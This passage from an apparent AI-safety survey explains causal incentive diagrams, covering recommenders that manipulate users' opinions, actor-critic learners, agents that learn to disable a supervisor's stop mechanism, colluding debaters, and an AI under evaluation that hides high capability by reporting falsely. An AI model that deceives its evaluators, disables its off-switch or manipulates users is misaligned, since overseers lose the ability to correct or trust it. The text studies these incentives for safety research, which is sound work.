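Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, because researchers often assume that all mechanisms are independent. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The principle fails for agents, because their decision rules adapt to other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues expect it to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training.

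The condition probably fails often for systems trained on human data. It can hold when designers write the utility function by hand, as with a fixed charge for the bandwidth a video uses. But if the utility comes from a model fitted to clicks, ratings or approval, its mechanism depends on how the people who supplied the data behave. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the related argument that understanding a system's incentives requires looking at the entire training setup as well as the objective.

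The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. A model trained on one post per user still learns from clicks. If the modeler adds a node for actual clicks, an arrow runs from the mechanism for that node to the utility mechanism, and the condition fails for the safer design too. But the designers want this dependence, because a recommender should adapt to what people like, so the modeler has to check which mechanism the arrow comes from.

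Even an arrow from the opinion mechanism does not prove manipulation. Suppose panda posts made people like pandas less. The click rate for panda posts in the old logs would then be lower, and the recommender would show fewer of these posts. Its decision rule would depend on how opinions respond to posts, but few people would object.

Kenton and colleagues left it to future work to extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, and later papers have done so only in part. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops mechanised graphs for several agents but adds arrows only into decision rules, so its graphs cannot represent the arrow between the opinion and utility mechanisms. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) proposes using such graphs to analyse the incentives of agents that follow different decision theories, but does not carry out that analysis.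 In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By that definition, the redesigned recommender never intends to change opinions, whatever data its designers used.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) comes closer to what a designer needs. It studies how to change a game so that one decision rule no longer depends on a particular mechanism, and it calls a change "incentive invariant" if it preserves the dependencies between mechanisms. Switching from old logs to one post per user is the opposite kind of change because it is meant to break a dependency. There still seems to be no general control test for graphs with dependent mechanisms.

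### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes in more detail the procedure that Kenton and colleagues think was intended in the 2021 proposal. The paper calls part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

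Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under evaluation and ā a default action. The agent maximises

E[U if the agent takes action a, with Z as it would be under ā].

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent would. If the person's position is delicate and the objective holds it fixed, the short way appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

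Designers can estimate Z under the default by simulating how it would develop under a trusted policy, using a rule for how it normally develops, or holding it at its present value. The 2021 redesign is equivalent to holding the user's opinions at their present value. If any of these estimates depends on the action being evaluated, the incentive returns.

Holding opinions fixed is the simplest option, but people change their minds without being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that keeps its users informed. A better default requires a model of how opinions develop. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes deriving this model either from existing theories, such as those in which people mostly accept what fits their current beliefs, or from data. Learning it from data brings back the original problem if the recorded users had already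 seen recommendations.

The designer must also choose the nodes and arrows, decide which variables are delicate, and observe those variables at least partly. Even then, experiments generally cannot reveal effects that extend over more than one time step. For example, a post may make a user more loyal to the platform, and loyalty may affect later clicks both directly and through opinions. The objective uses the loyalty that would result from a for the direct path, and the loyalty that would result from ā for the path through opinions. No single run shows both, as with the strength of a control incentive, so designers need further assumptions outside a simulation.

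Armstrong and Gorman show how ordinary data can leave the objective undetermined. A mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent, who carries either a longsword or a flashy, expensive mace. The weapons are equally good. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how to use it. The designers want to ignore the change in opinion and keep the change in skill, so the system has to predict what a player with the new skill and the old opinion would buy.

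In this game the two changes always occur together, so the data contains no such player. A predictor that attributes the purchase of a mace to opinion gives the intended result. One that attributes it to skill fits the data equally well, but the system then keeps promoting the mace. Because of the same ambiguity, nobody could tell from the logs whether agitation or the post itself caused the extra click. One of the researchers behind the diagrams replied that they had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to separate deliberate control from side effects.

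### What the toy recommender did

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The recommenders learn to predict what users will click, and copies of the most successful recommenders occasionally replace the least successful ones.

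This selection step favours recommenders that make users more predictable, so the researchers changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. They treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate because earning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They tried all three defaults: preferences under random recommendations, preferences that shift slightly towards each user's favourite topic, and preferences fixed at their starting values.

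Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the simulated random policy slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even under completely random recommendations, because the simulated users grow to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing each user the same few topics, which speeds up the drift even if nothing rewards the drift.

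An older remedy from Krueger and colleagues illustrates the same problem. They had moved recommenders between separate groups of users so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it caused. In the new experiment, moving the recommenders reduced preference drift at first by slowing learning, but later it made them more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

The researchers could compute the defaults because they knew the simulation's rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether designers could estimate defaults for real users. It shows that removing an incentive is not enough if ordinary good performance also changes people. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate variable stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. An example can prove that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

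Carey later defined "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether it helps the agent or is only a side effect. The redesigned recommender's diagram cannot rule out this broader kind of influence on opinions, because it still has an arrow from posts to opinions.

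## An actor-critic learner: uncertainty about which parts are agents

The recommender in the last case had one decision node with a clear place in the diagram. But many AI systems have several parts that learn from each other, and a modeler may not know which to draw as decisions. If the modeler draws an adaptive part as an ordinary chance node, the control test can give false reassurance even when every arrow is correct.

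Actor-critic learners are a standard example from reinforcement learning. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. The critic improves by comparing its estimates with the rewards that follow.

Kenton and colleagues draw a version that acts only once. The critic's output Q is a list with one estimate per action. The actor chooses an action A, which influences a state S, and S determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

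Suppose this learner recommends posts. It can show a neutral post (A = 0) or a provocative one (A = 1). S is 1 if the user becomes agitated, and R is 1 if the user clicks. Provocative posts agitate 60% of users and neutral posts agitate 20%. Agitated users always click and calm users never do. An accurate critic estimates an expected reward of 0.2 for the neutral post and 0.6 for the provocative one, so the actor chooses the provocative post. The system as a whole has learned to agitate users because agitation brings clicks.

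### A diagram with only the critic as an agent

The arrows in this system are A → S → R → W, Q → Y, A → Y and Y → W. No information link runs from Q to A, because the actor adapts to the critic's estimates over many rounds of training instead of reading them before each action.

A modeler could reasonably see the actor as a mechanical part that follows advice. The diagram would then have one decision, Q, and one utility, W, with A as a chance node. The only directed path from Q to W runs through Y, so the control test excludes a control incentive on S and R. The modeler would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence whether users become agitated or click. Kenton and colleagues credit this objection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who raised it privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

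The test is correct when the actor's behaviour stays fixed, because the critic then cannot change the user's state and so gains nothing through it. This result does not extend to the whole system. Checking the condition from the previous case would have revealed this, because A is a chance node in this diagram but its mechanism responds to the critic's.

Adding an arrow from Q to A does not solve the problem. The test would then allow a control incentive on S and R, but for the wrong reason, because a critic that could steer the actor would gain by making clicks predictable rather than frequent. With accurate estimates, the critic's expected squared error is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 for provocative posts and 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 for neutral ones. It would therefore do best by underrating provocative posts until the actor stopped choosing them, whereas the real system seeks them out.

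### Two agents or one

Kenton and colleagues give two diagrams that they consider accurate. The first keeps all the arrows and draws both A and Q as decisions. The second is coarser and omits the critic, leaving only A → S → R, with R as the utility.

| Diagram | Decisions and their utilities | Control incentive on the user's state |
|---|---|---|
| Critic only | Q for W | Excluded, which is misleading about the system |
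| Two agents | A for Y, Q for W | The single-agent test does not apply |
| Coarse | A for R | Allowed |

The test finds nothing when applied to each agent in the two-agent diagram separately, because the actor's path to its utility is A → Y and the critic's is Q → Y → W, and neither passes through S. The actor and critic influence users together, since the critic learns which posts bring clicks and the actor chooses the posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that diagrams like this need a new incentive concept that captures joint influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* also leaves extending incentive analysis to several agents for future work.

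Drawing a doubtful causal arrow was usually the cautious choice, but no similar rule works for doubtful decision nodes. The two-agent diagram has more decision nodes than the coarse one, yet only the coarse one produces the warning.

Kenton and colleagues did not prove that the coarse diagram is valid. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supplied a proof. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if the two agree after every change that can be translated from one to the other:

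P_detailed(τ(V) after change y) = P_coarse(V\* after change ω(y)).

Here V and V\* are the variables of the two models, τ maps values of the detailed variables to values of the coarse ones, and ω does the same for changes to mechanisms.

In the actor-critic case, let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that each action leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in each state. The expected reward of action a is

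s_a · r₁ + (1 − s_a) · r₀.

The critic's estimates are these two numbers, and the actor picks the action with the larger one. A single agent that maximised the reward would do the same. So if someone changes how posts affect users or how users' moods affect clicks, both models predict the same new choice of post.

The proof assumes that the critic estimates both actions correctly, but the critic's utility penalises only errors about the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic wrongly estimates 0.1 for provocative posts and correctly estimates 0.2 for neutral ones. The actor chooses neutral posts, for which the estimate is accurate, so neither part can gain by changing alone. The system would stay at a click rate of 20%, while the coarse model predicts 60%. The coarse diagram is therefore right only if the learner tries each action often enough to correct such errors.

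The coarse model also has no node for the critic, so it cannot predict the effect of changing the critic. For example, if engineers froze the critic's estimates, the actor would stop responding to changes in users' behaviour, but the model would not show this.

### An experimental test for agents

To decide which nodes are decisions, Kenton and colleagues start by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

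The comparison with the rock explains why Kenton and colleagues look at what a system would do after a change. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could include the rock, and that it doesn't work for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, whose behaviour already has the shortest possible description.

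Their procedure uses mechanism nodes, which represent how each variable depends on its causes:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, make the variables directly downstream of W ignore it. Check whether V's mechanism still responds. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not just for its effects.
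3. Now make the variables directly downstream of V ignore it. Check whether V's mechanism stops responding. If it does, V was adapting because of its effects.
4. An arrow that passes both checks is a **terminal arrow**. Label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse on the ice from the previous case is an example. It chooses a direction D, ends up at position X and gets utility U, which is 1 if it finds the cheese. Let p be the probability that it doesn't slip, originally 0.75, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right, originally 0.9. A mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

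The experimenter changes p and q and gives the mouse time to learn about each change:

| p | q | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | The mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75, then 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays the same |

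The first three rows show that the mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the placing of the cheese, so each of these mechanisms has an arrow into the decision rule. In the fourth row, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, and the mouse stops responding to the ice. Position therefore matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal.

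U has nothing downstream, so the arrow from its mechanism passes the first check automatically. In the last row, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese. The arrow therefore passes the second check too and is terminal. The procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

In the recommender example, suppose provocative posts start to calm users and agitate only 10% of them. The critic's estimates become 0.2 and 0.1, and the actor switches to neutral posts. But if the experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 0.2 and 0.6, the actor keeps choosing provocative posts. So there is an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's decision rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. The terminal arrows run from the mechanism of W to the critic's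 rule and from the mechanism of Y to the actor's. These two terminal arrows are not connected, so the procedure identifies two agents and would have prevented the mistake in the critic-only diagram.

### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Each of them rules out a different kind of error:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
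|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected through the effects of its decisions, and no two agents share a utility | The procedure merges agents, splits one into two or misses one |
| Every agent responds optimally to every change | A mouse that goes right out of habit never responds, so the procedure finds no agent |
| Agents always break ties in the same way | With p at 0.5, a mouse might switch sides for no reason when the cheese moves, so the terminal arrow fails the second check and the procedure misses the decision |
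| Only decision rules have incoming terminal arrows | The procedure labels some other variable a decision |
| Experimenters can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way | If they can only vary q between 0.6 and 0.9, the mouse always goes right and the procedure finds no agent |

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails, for example, in an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it must infer from the human's actions. The two share a utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

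The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a city sets speeding fines and cares only about how fast people drive. The fine affects the drivers' utility, and their speed affects the city's utility. If the experimenter holds the drivers' decision rule fixed, the fine has no effect on anything the city cares about, so the city doesn't respond to any change. The procedure then labels both the fine and the city's utility as chance variables. An AI that gains only through the way people adapt to it could go undetected for the same reason.

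The procedure also requires many experiments. Kenton estimated in an online comment that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs to test, but an arrow may show up only under particular settings of the other variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair could require testing under 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings of the other 18.

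Carey raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper. The variables in a physical system are not already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, so somebody has to decide what counts as a policy. Carey thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents, more than it offered a practical way to do it. Everitt, a co-author, replied that repeated interaction gives a natural division, because whatever stays constant within a round but can change between rounds is a mechanism.

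That division is less clear for agents that reflect. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov points out that a person can change their whole policy after a single event, and that other people can anticipate this. He also argues that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeler's imagination. Everitt thinks the experiments need only be possible in principle, because their main purpose is to make arguments precise. This defence works well for the actor-critic learner, where engineers know the training algorithm and can work out how each part would respond, but it is weaker for a system whose structure nobody knows.

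### Whether the training process is part of the system

Whether something is an agent can also depend on where the modeler draws the boundary of the system. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

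The same applies to a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The policy adapts to its environment during training but generally stops adapting once engineers freeze it, so the training process is an agent and the frozen policy usually isn't. Everitt extends the idea to reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Everitt distinguishes such systems from "proper agents" like humans, which can adapt to a new environment without repeating the process that created them.

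If the recommender stops learning after training, it can still do harm, because it will keep showing provocative posts and agitating 60% of its users even if agitation no longer brings clicks. A safety analyst who looked only at the frozen policy might find no agent and miss the reason for its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, the causal model should often include the process that created the system.

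Even when the boundary is settled, the choice of variables affects the labels. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which determines how the thermometer is built and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the utility if it omits correctness. All three models are reasonable descriptions of the same situation.

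Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this holds for agency in general. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. Each of these properties, they argue, depends on a choice by the observer:

- The boundary of a learning algorithm could enclose its entire neural network or only the last few layers.
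- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model, for which they cite Kenton and colleagues.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- A frozen policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if it has to respond differently to the same input.

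The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a reference frame, and a proof, to later work.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A thermostat fails this condition because its rules are fixed.

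But Kagan and colleagues' condition also can settle the question only after someone has decided what the system includes. The frozen recommender has fixed rules, while the recommender together with its training process has rules that change.

Two modelers can choose different variables, but each diagram must still correctly predict what happens after a change, so frame-dependence does not make every diagram equally good. The coarse actor-critic diagram meets this requirement when the critic's estimates are accurate. The critic-only diagram, with the actor's behaviour fixed, wrongly predicts that the choice of post will stay the same when users start to respond differently.

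*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' but also requires that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. In the actor-critic learner, the actor generates the actions and the critic estimates their outcomes, so this definition supports drawing the pair as one agent. Leventov reached a similar view by treating the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision.

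### Agents whose actions people can override

Confusing mechanisms with ordinary variables can also misrepresent what an agent knows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learners whose actions a supervisor may override. The usual model of reinforcement learning assumes that the system carries out whatever action the policy selects. The definition in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* adds a function

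P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes place in state s if the agent has policy π.

In their original diagram, they drew the policy as a decision node with an arrow into it from the override. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they included the arrow because the agent might learn the pattern of interruptions during training. But an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which implies that the agent knew about the override when it decided, and it did not.

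Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram to separate the two ideas. The agent makes a decision D, and a chance node X represents the action taken after any override. Only X affects the state. An arrow runs from the mechanism of X to the agent's decision rule because the agent can adapt to the pattern of overrides. No information link runs from X to D, because the agent doesn't know when it decides whether an override will happen this time.

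Whether that arrow exists depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose a task is worth 1, and supervisors stop half of all attempts. Before starting, the agent can disable their stop mechanism, which reduces its payoff by 0.2. Leaving the mechanism in place gives an expected utility of 0.5, and disabling it gives 0.8, so an agent that takes overrides into account will disable it. An agent that assumes its next action will go ahead expects 1 if it leaves the mechanism in place and 0.8 if it disables it, so it leaves the mechanism in place.

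The survey describes Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as making this second assumption. A version of another algorithm, SARSA, learns from the actions that actually take place and tries to disable the off switch. Kenton and colleagues' arrow is correct for an optimal agent, but Q-learning violates their assumption of optimal responses. In this example the violation makes the system safer, and Langlois and Everitt suggest that developers consider such effects when choosing an algorithm.

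### Groups that act as one agent

The actor and the critic pursued different utilities but together behaved like a single agent that maximised the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when this happens in general. They consider a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as those of one rational, goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour. Any behaviour is optimal for a constant utility, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change elsewhere in the model.

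A shared goal is not enough to make a group one agent. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If both currently choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges agents with a shared utility, which matters in this example because the merged diagram would predict a utility of 2 from a pair that might be stuck at 1. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does behave like one agent if each member chooses assuming that the other will respond in the best way. If two outcomes tie for best, the members also need a common way to break the tie, or they may aim for different outcomes.

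The match between a group and a single agent can also be approximate. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model with one agent per country predicted the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that always predicts the levels from before the change.

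| Voting method | Average error with one agent per country | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that reward honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result follows from the setup, because that voting method maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and this sum has the same form as the utility that the model gives a country. The median vote is a better test, and treating each country as an agent still removes almost 90% of the error. Under the third method, the outcome depends heavily on which citizen decides, so even a model that is right on average would have large errors. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether those countries behave like agents on average.

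Showing that a group is not an agent would be more useful for safety. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they could act as one agent with a different goal, and the method could fail.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. If no member's decision rule responds to any other mechanism in the model, and the coarse description of the variables on which the group's decision depends loses no information, then the group is at most a trivial agent. They suggest that such results could help provide assurance about debate.

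This theorem doesn't apply to debaters in training, because their decision rules adapt to the judge and to each other. It can apply to frozen debaters, but only because the model leaves out the training that shaped them, just as the thermostat model leaves out the thermostat's designers. To look for collusion, researchers could change which arguments the judge rewards, retrain the debaters and check whether a model that treats them as one agent predicts their new behaviour better than a model that treats them as two opponents.

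## An AI under evaluation that misreads the test: a separate diagram for each agent

A modeler may know which parts of a system are agents and draw every arrow correctly, and still mispredict an agent that has a different picture of its situation. The agent's behaviour follows from the diagram it believes, while the consequences follow from the real one. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, study this problem using a human who evaluates an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. (MAID is short for multi-agent influence diagram.)

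The AI's capability C is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes C and then reports either high or low capability. It gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

The human is testing honesty and sees both the AI's capability and its report. Deploying an honest AI gives the human a payoff of 1, deploying a dishonest one gives −5, and not deploying gives 0. But the AI believes it is facing a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only the report. It thinks the human gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capability, −5 for deploying one with high capability, and 0 for not deploying.

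The two diagrams differ by two arrows, which are in the real diagram but not the AI's: an information link from C to the human's decision and an arrow from the report to the human's utility.

In one Nash equilibrium of the real diagram, the AI is honest and the human deploys it exactly when the report matches its capability. Both get a utility of 1 and, as in any Nash equilibrium, neither could gain by changing its policy alone.

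In the AI's diagram, one equilibrium is for the AI to report low capability every time and for the human to deploy it whenever it does. The report then tells the human nothing, but deployment still has a positive expected value:

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−5) = 0.4.

This would no longer hold if the probability of high capability were above one sixth.

In reality, the AI follows the policy from its own diagram and the human follows the policy from the real one. If the AI's capability is low, its report is true and the human deploys it. If its capability is high, it reports low, and the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy it. The AI's expected utility is 0.8, although it expected 1.

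These two policies are not an equilibrium of either diagram. In the real diagram, an AI with high capability would gain 2 by telling the truth. In the AI's diagram, the human cannot follow the human's policy, because it depends on a capability the human can't see.

The real diagram does have an equilibrium with the same outcome, in which the human threatens never to deploy an AI with high capability, so such an AI gains nothing from honesty. But the threat is not credible, because a human who received an honest report of high capability would gain 1 by deploying the AI.

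The same payoffs show what happens if the AI makes the opposite mistake:

| Real test | Test the AI believes in | Report if capability is high | Does the human deploy an AI with high capability? | AI's expected utility | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honesty | High | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty | Capability | Low | No | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Capability | Capability | Low | Yes | 1 | 0.4 |
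| Capability | Honesty | High | No | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the AI is honest only because it wrongly believes the human can check its report. If it discovered the mistake, it would start hiding high capability, and the human's expected utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.4.

The incentive tests also give different results for the two diagrams. Fixing the human's policy turns the human's decision into a chance node, leaving the AI as the only agent. The real diagram has a path from C through the human's decision to the AI's utility, so it allows a response incentive on C. In the AI's diagram, the only path from C to its utility runs through its own report, so the test rules out a response incentive. Designers who want the report to depend on the capability therefore have to run the test on the AI's diagram. If they used only the real diagram, they might conclude that the human's ability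 to check the report is enough to make the AI honest.

### Diagrams that include beliefs

An incomplete-information influence diagram represents both the real situation and what every agent believes about it. Foxabbott and colleagues define it as a triple (N, S\*, 𝒮), where N is the set of agents, 𝒮 is a set of subjective diagrams, and S\* is the correct member of 𝒮. Each subjective diagram S contains a multi-agent influence diagram, which describes a possible game, and a probability distribution P_i^S over 𝒮 for each agent i, which describes what that agent believes in that game.

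The evaluation game needs only two subjective diagrams:

| Subjective diagram | Test | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| S^H (correct) | Honesty | S^H | S^A |
| S^A | Capability | S^A | S^A |

These two rows determine the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs at every depth. The human knows that the AI believes S^A. The AI believes that the human also believes S^A, that the human knows the AI believes it, and so on.

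The definition includes a coherence condition, which requires agents to know their own beliefs:

P_i^S({S′ ∈ 𝒮 : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1.

An agent must assign zero probability to any subjective diagram in which its beliefs differ from its actual beliefs. The AI meets this condition because it is certain of S^A in both rows. It can still be wrong about everything else, including the human's beliefs.

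Most work on games with incomplete information also assumes a common prior. This means that all agents started from the same probability distribution p and disagree only because they have since observed different things. For every agent i and every subjective diagram S′, the beliefs must then satisfy

p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) · p(S).

The AI gives S^H no probability in either row, so this formula gives p(S^H) = 0. Under this prior, the real situation is impossible, so the human could not have become certain of it by learning. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the game has no common prior. Strictly, the printed condition holds if p puts all its weight on S^A, so it should also require p to give the correct diagram some probability.

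An AI that is merely unsure about the test can share a prior with the human. Suppose the AI gives probability r to the honesty test and 1 − r to the capability test, and the human knows which one is real. If the AI's capability is high, an honest report has expected utility r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 and a false one has 1 − 2r, so the AI is honest if r is above one half. Any r above zero is compatible with a common prior, because the human has learned something that the AI has not.

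A single diagram can represent this kind of doubt. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013; originally 2000) adds one node for whether an agent has observed a variable and another for what the agent saw, which may be "unknown". In its example of an international crisis, the United States does not know whether Iraq has tested the effectiveness of an anthrax vaccine. The private information in the later off-switch game is also of this milder kind.

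Economists have long argued about the common prior. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) responds to doubts about whether the assumption means anything when there was no stage before the agents received their information. Those doubts seem relevant to an AI and its evaluator, who may never have shared a starting point.

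### Why Nash equilibrium fits badly

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an incomplete-information influence diagram has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and the agents remember what they have seen and done. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. But a policy must also cover situations that the agent considers impossible. For example, the human's policy must specify what the human would do in the capability test. The human is certain that this test is not taking place, so any behaviour in it counts as optimal.

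In the equilibrium that Foxabbott and colleagues describe, the AI always reports low capability. The human deploys honest AIs in the honesty test and would decide at random in the capability test. The random decision makes no sense given the AI's beliefs, because the AI thinks the human believes the test is the capability test, where the best response to the AI's policy is to deploy the AI. The definition doesn't explain why the AI should expect a random decision instead.

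The example has many other equilibria. If the human would decide at random in the capability test, the AI expects every report to do equally well, so it could always report low, always report high, tell the truth or report the opposite. The human's policy in the real test is a best response to all of these, so Nash equilibrium does not rule out any reporting policy.

One defence of Nash equilibrium is that agents might reach it by learning from repeated play. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996) argues that this requires quite restrictive assumptions when there is no common prior. In the evaluation game, for example, the AI expects the human to deploy it every time it reports low capability, so a single refusal would show that some of its beliefs were wrong. Experience that taught the AI how the human behaves would probably also correct its beliefs about the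 test.

Rationalizability is a weaker concept that does not need a common prior. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* explains that a strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some beliefs about the other players' strategies, provided that those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind. This rules out the random human, but it doesn't determine what the AI will report. In the AI's diagram, the report affects utilities only through the human's reaction. If the AI thought the human would read "high" as a sign of low capability, it would always report high.

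### Repeated best response

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a solution for agents that reason about each other to a limited depth. At depth 0, an agent treats the other agents' policies as fixed and faces an ordinary decision problem. At each greater depth, agents have beliefs about diagrams of lower depth. The method starts at the lowest depth, replaces the beliefs there with a best response, and works upwards until every agent in the real diagram has a policy.

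The evaluation game has depth 3 if the AI believes that the human expects an honest report:

1. In the AI's picture of the human's reasoning, the human faces a capability test and trusts the report. Deploying the AI gives 1 after a low report and −5 after a high one, so the human deploys it only after a low report.
2. The AI responds to this policy by always reporting low. It expects the human to deploy it every time.
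3. The human knows how the AI reasons and therefore expects it always to report low. Because the human also sees the AI's capability, the best response is to deploy the AI exactly when the report is true.

As expected, a highly capable AI hides its capability and the human refuses. The empty threat also disappears, because the human chooses the best action for each possible combination of capability and report.

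The result depends on the assumption at the bottom. Suppose the AI instead believed that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth. It would then expect to be deployed only after a high report, so it would always report high. The human would recognize this and refuse to deploy the 90% of AIs whose capability is low. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that the AI might expect the human to trust it because honesty is the default expectation. This seems reasonable, but the method cannot supply the assumption. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) likewise criticizes a related theory of limited reasoning for not explaining the beliefs it starts from.

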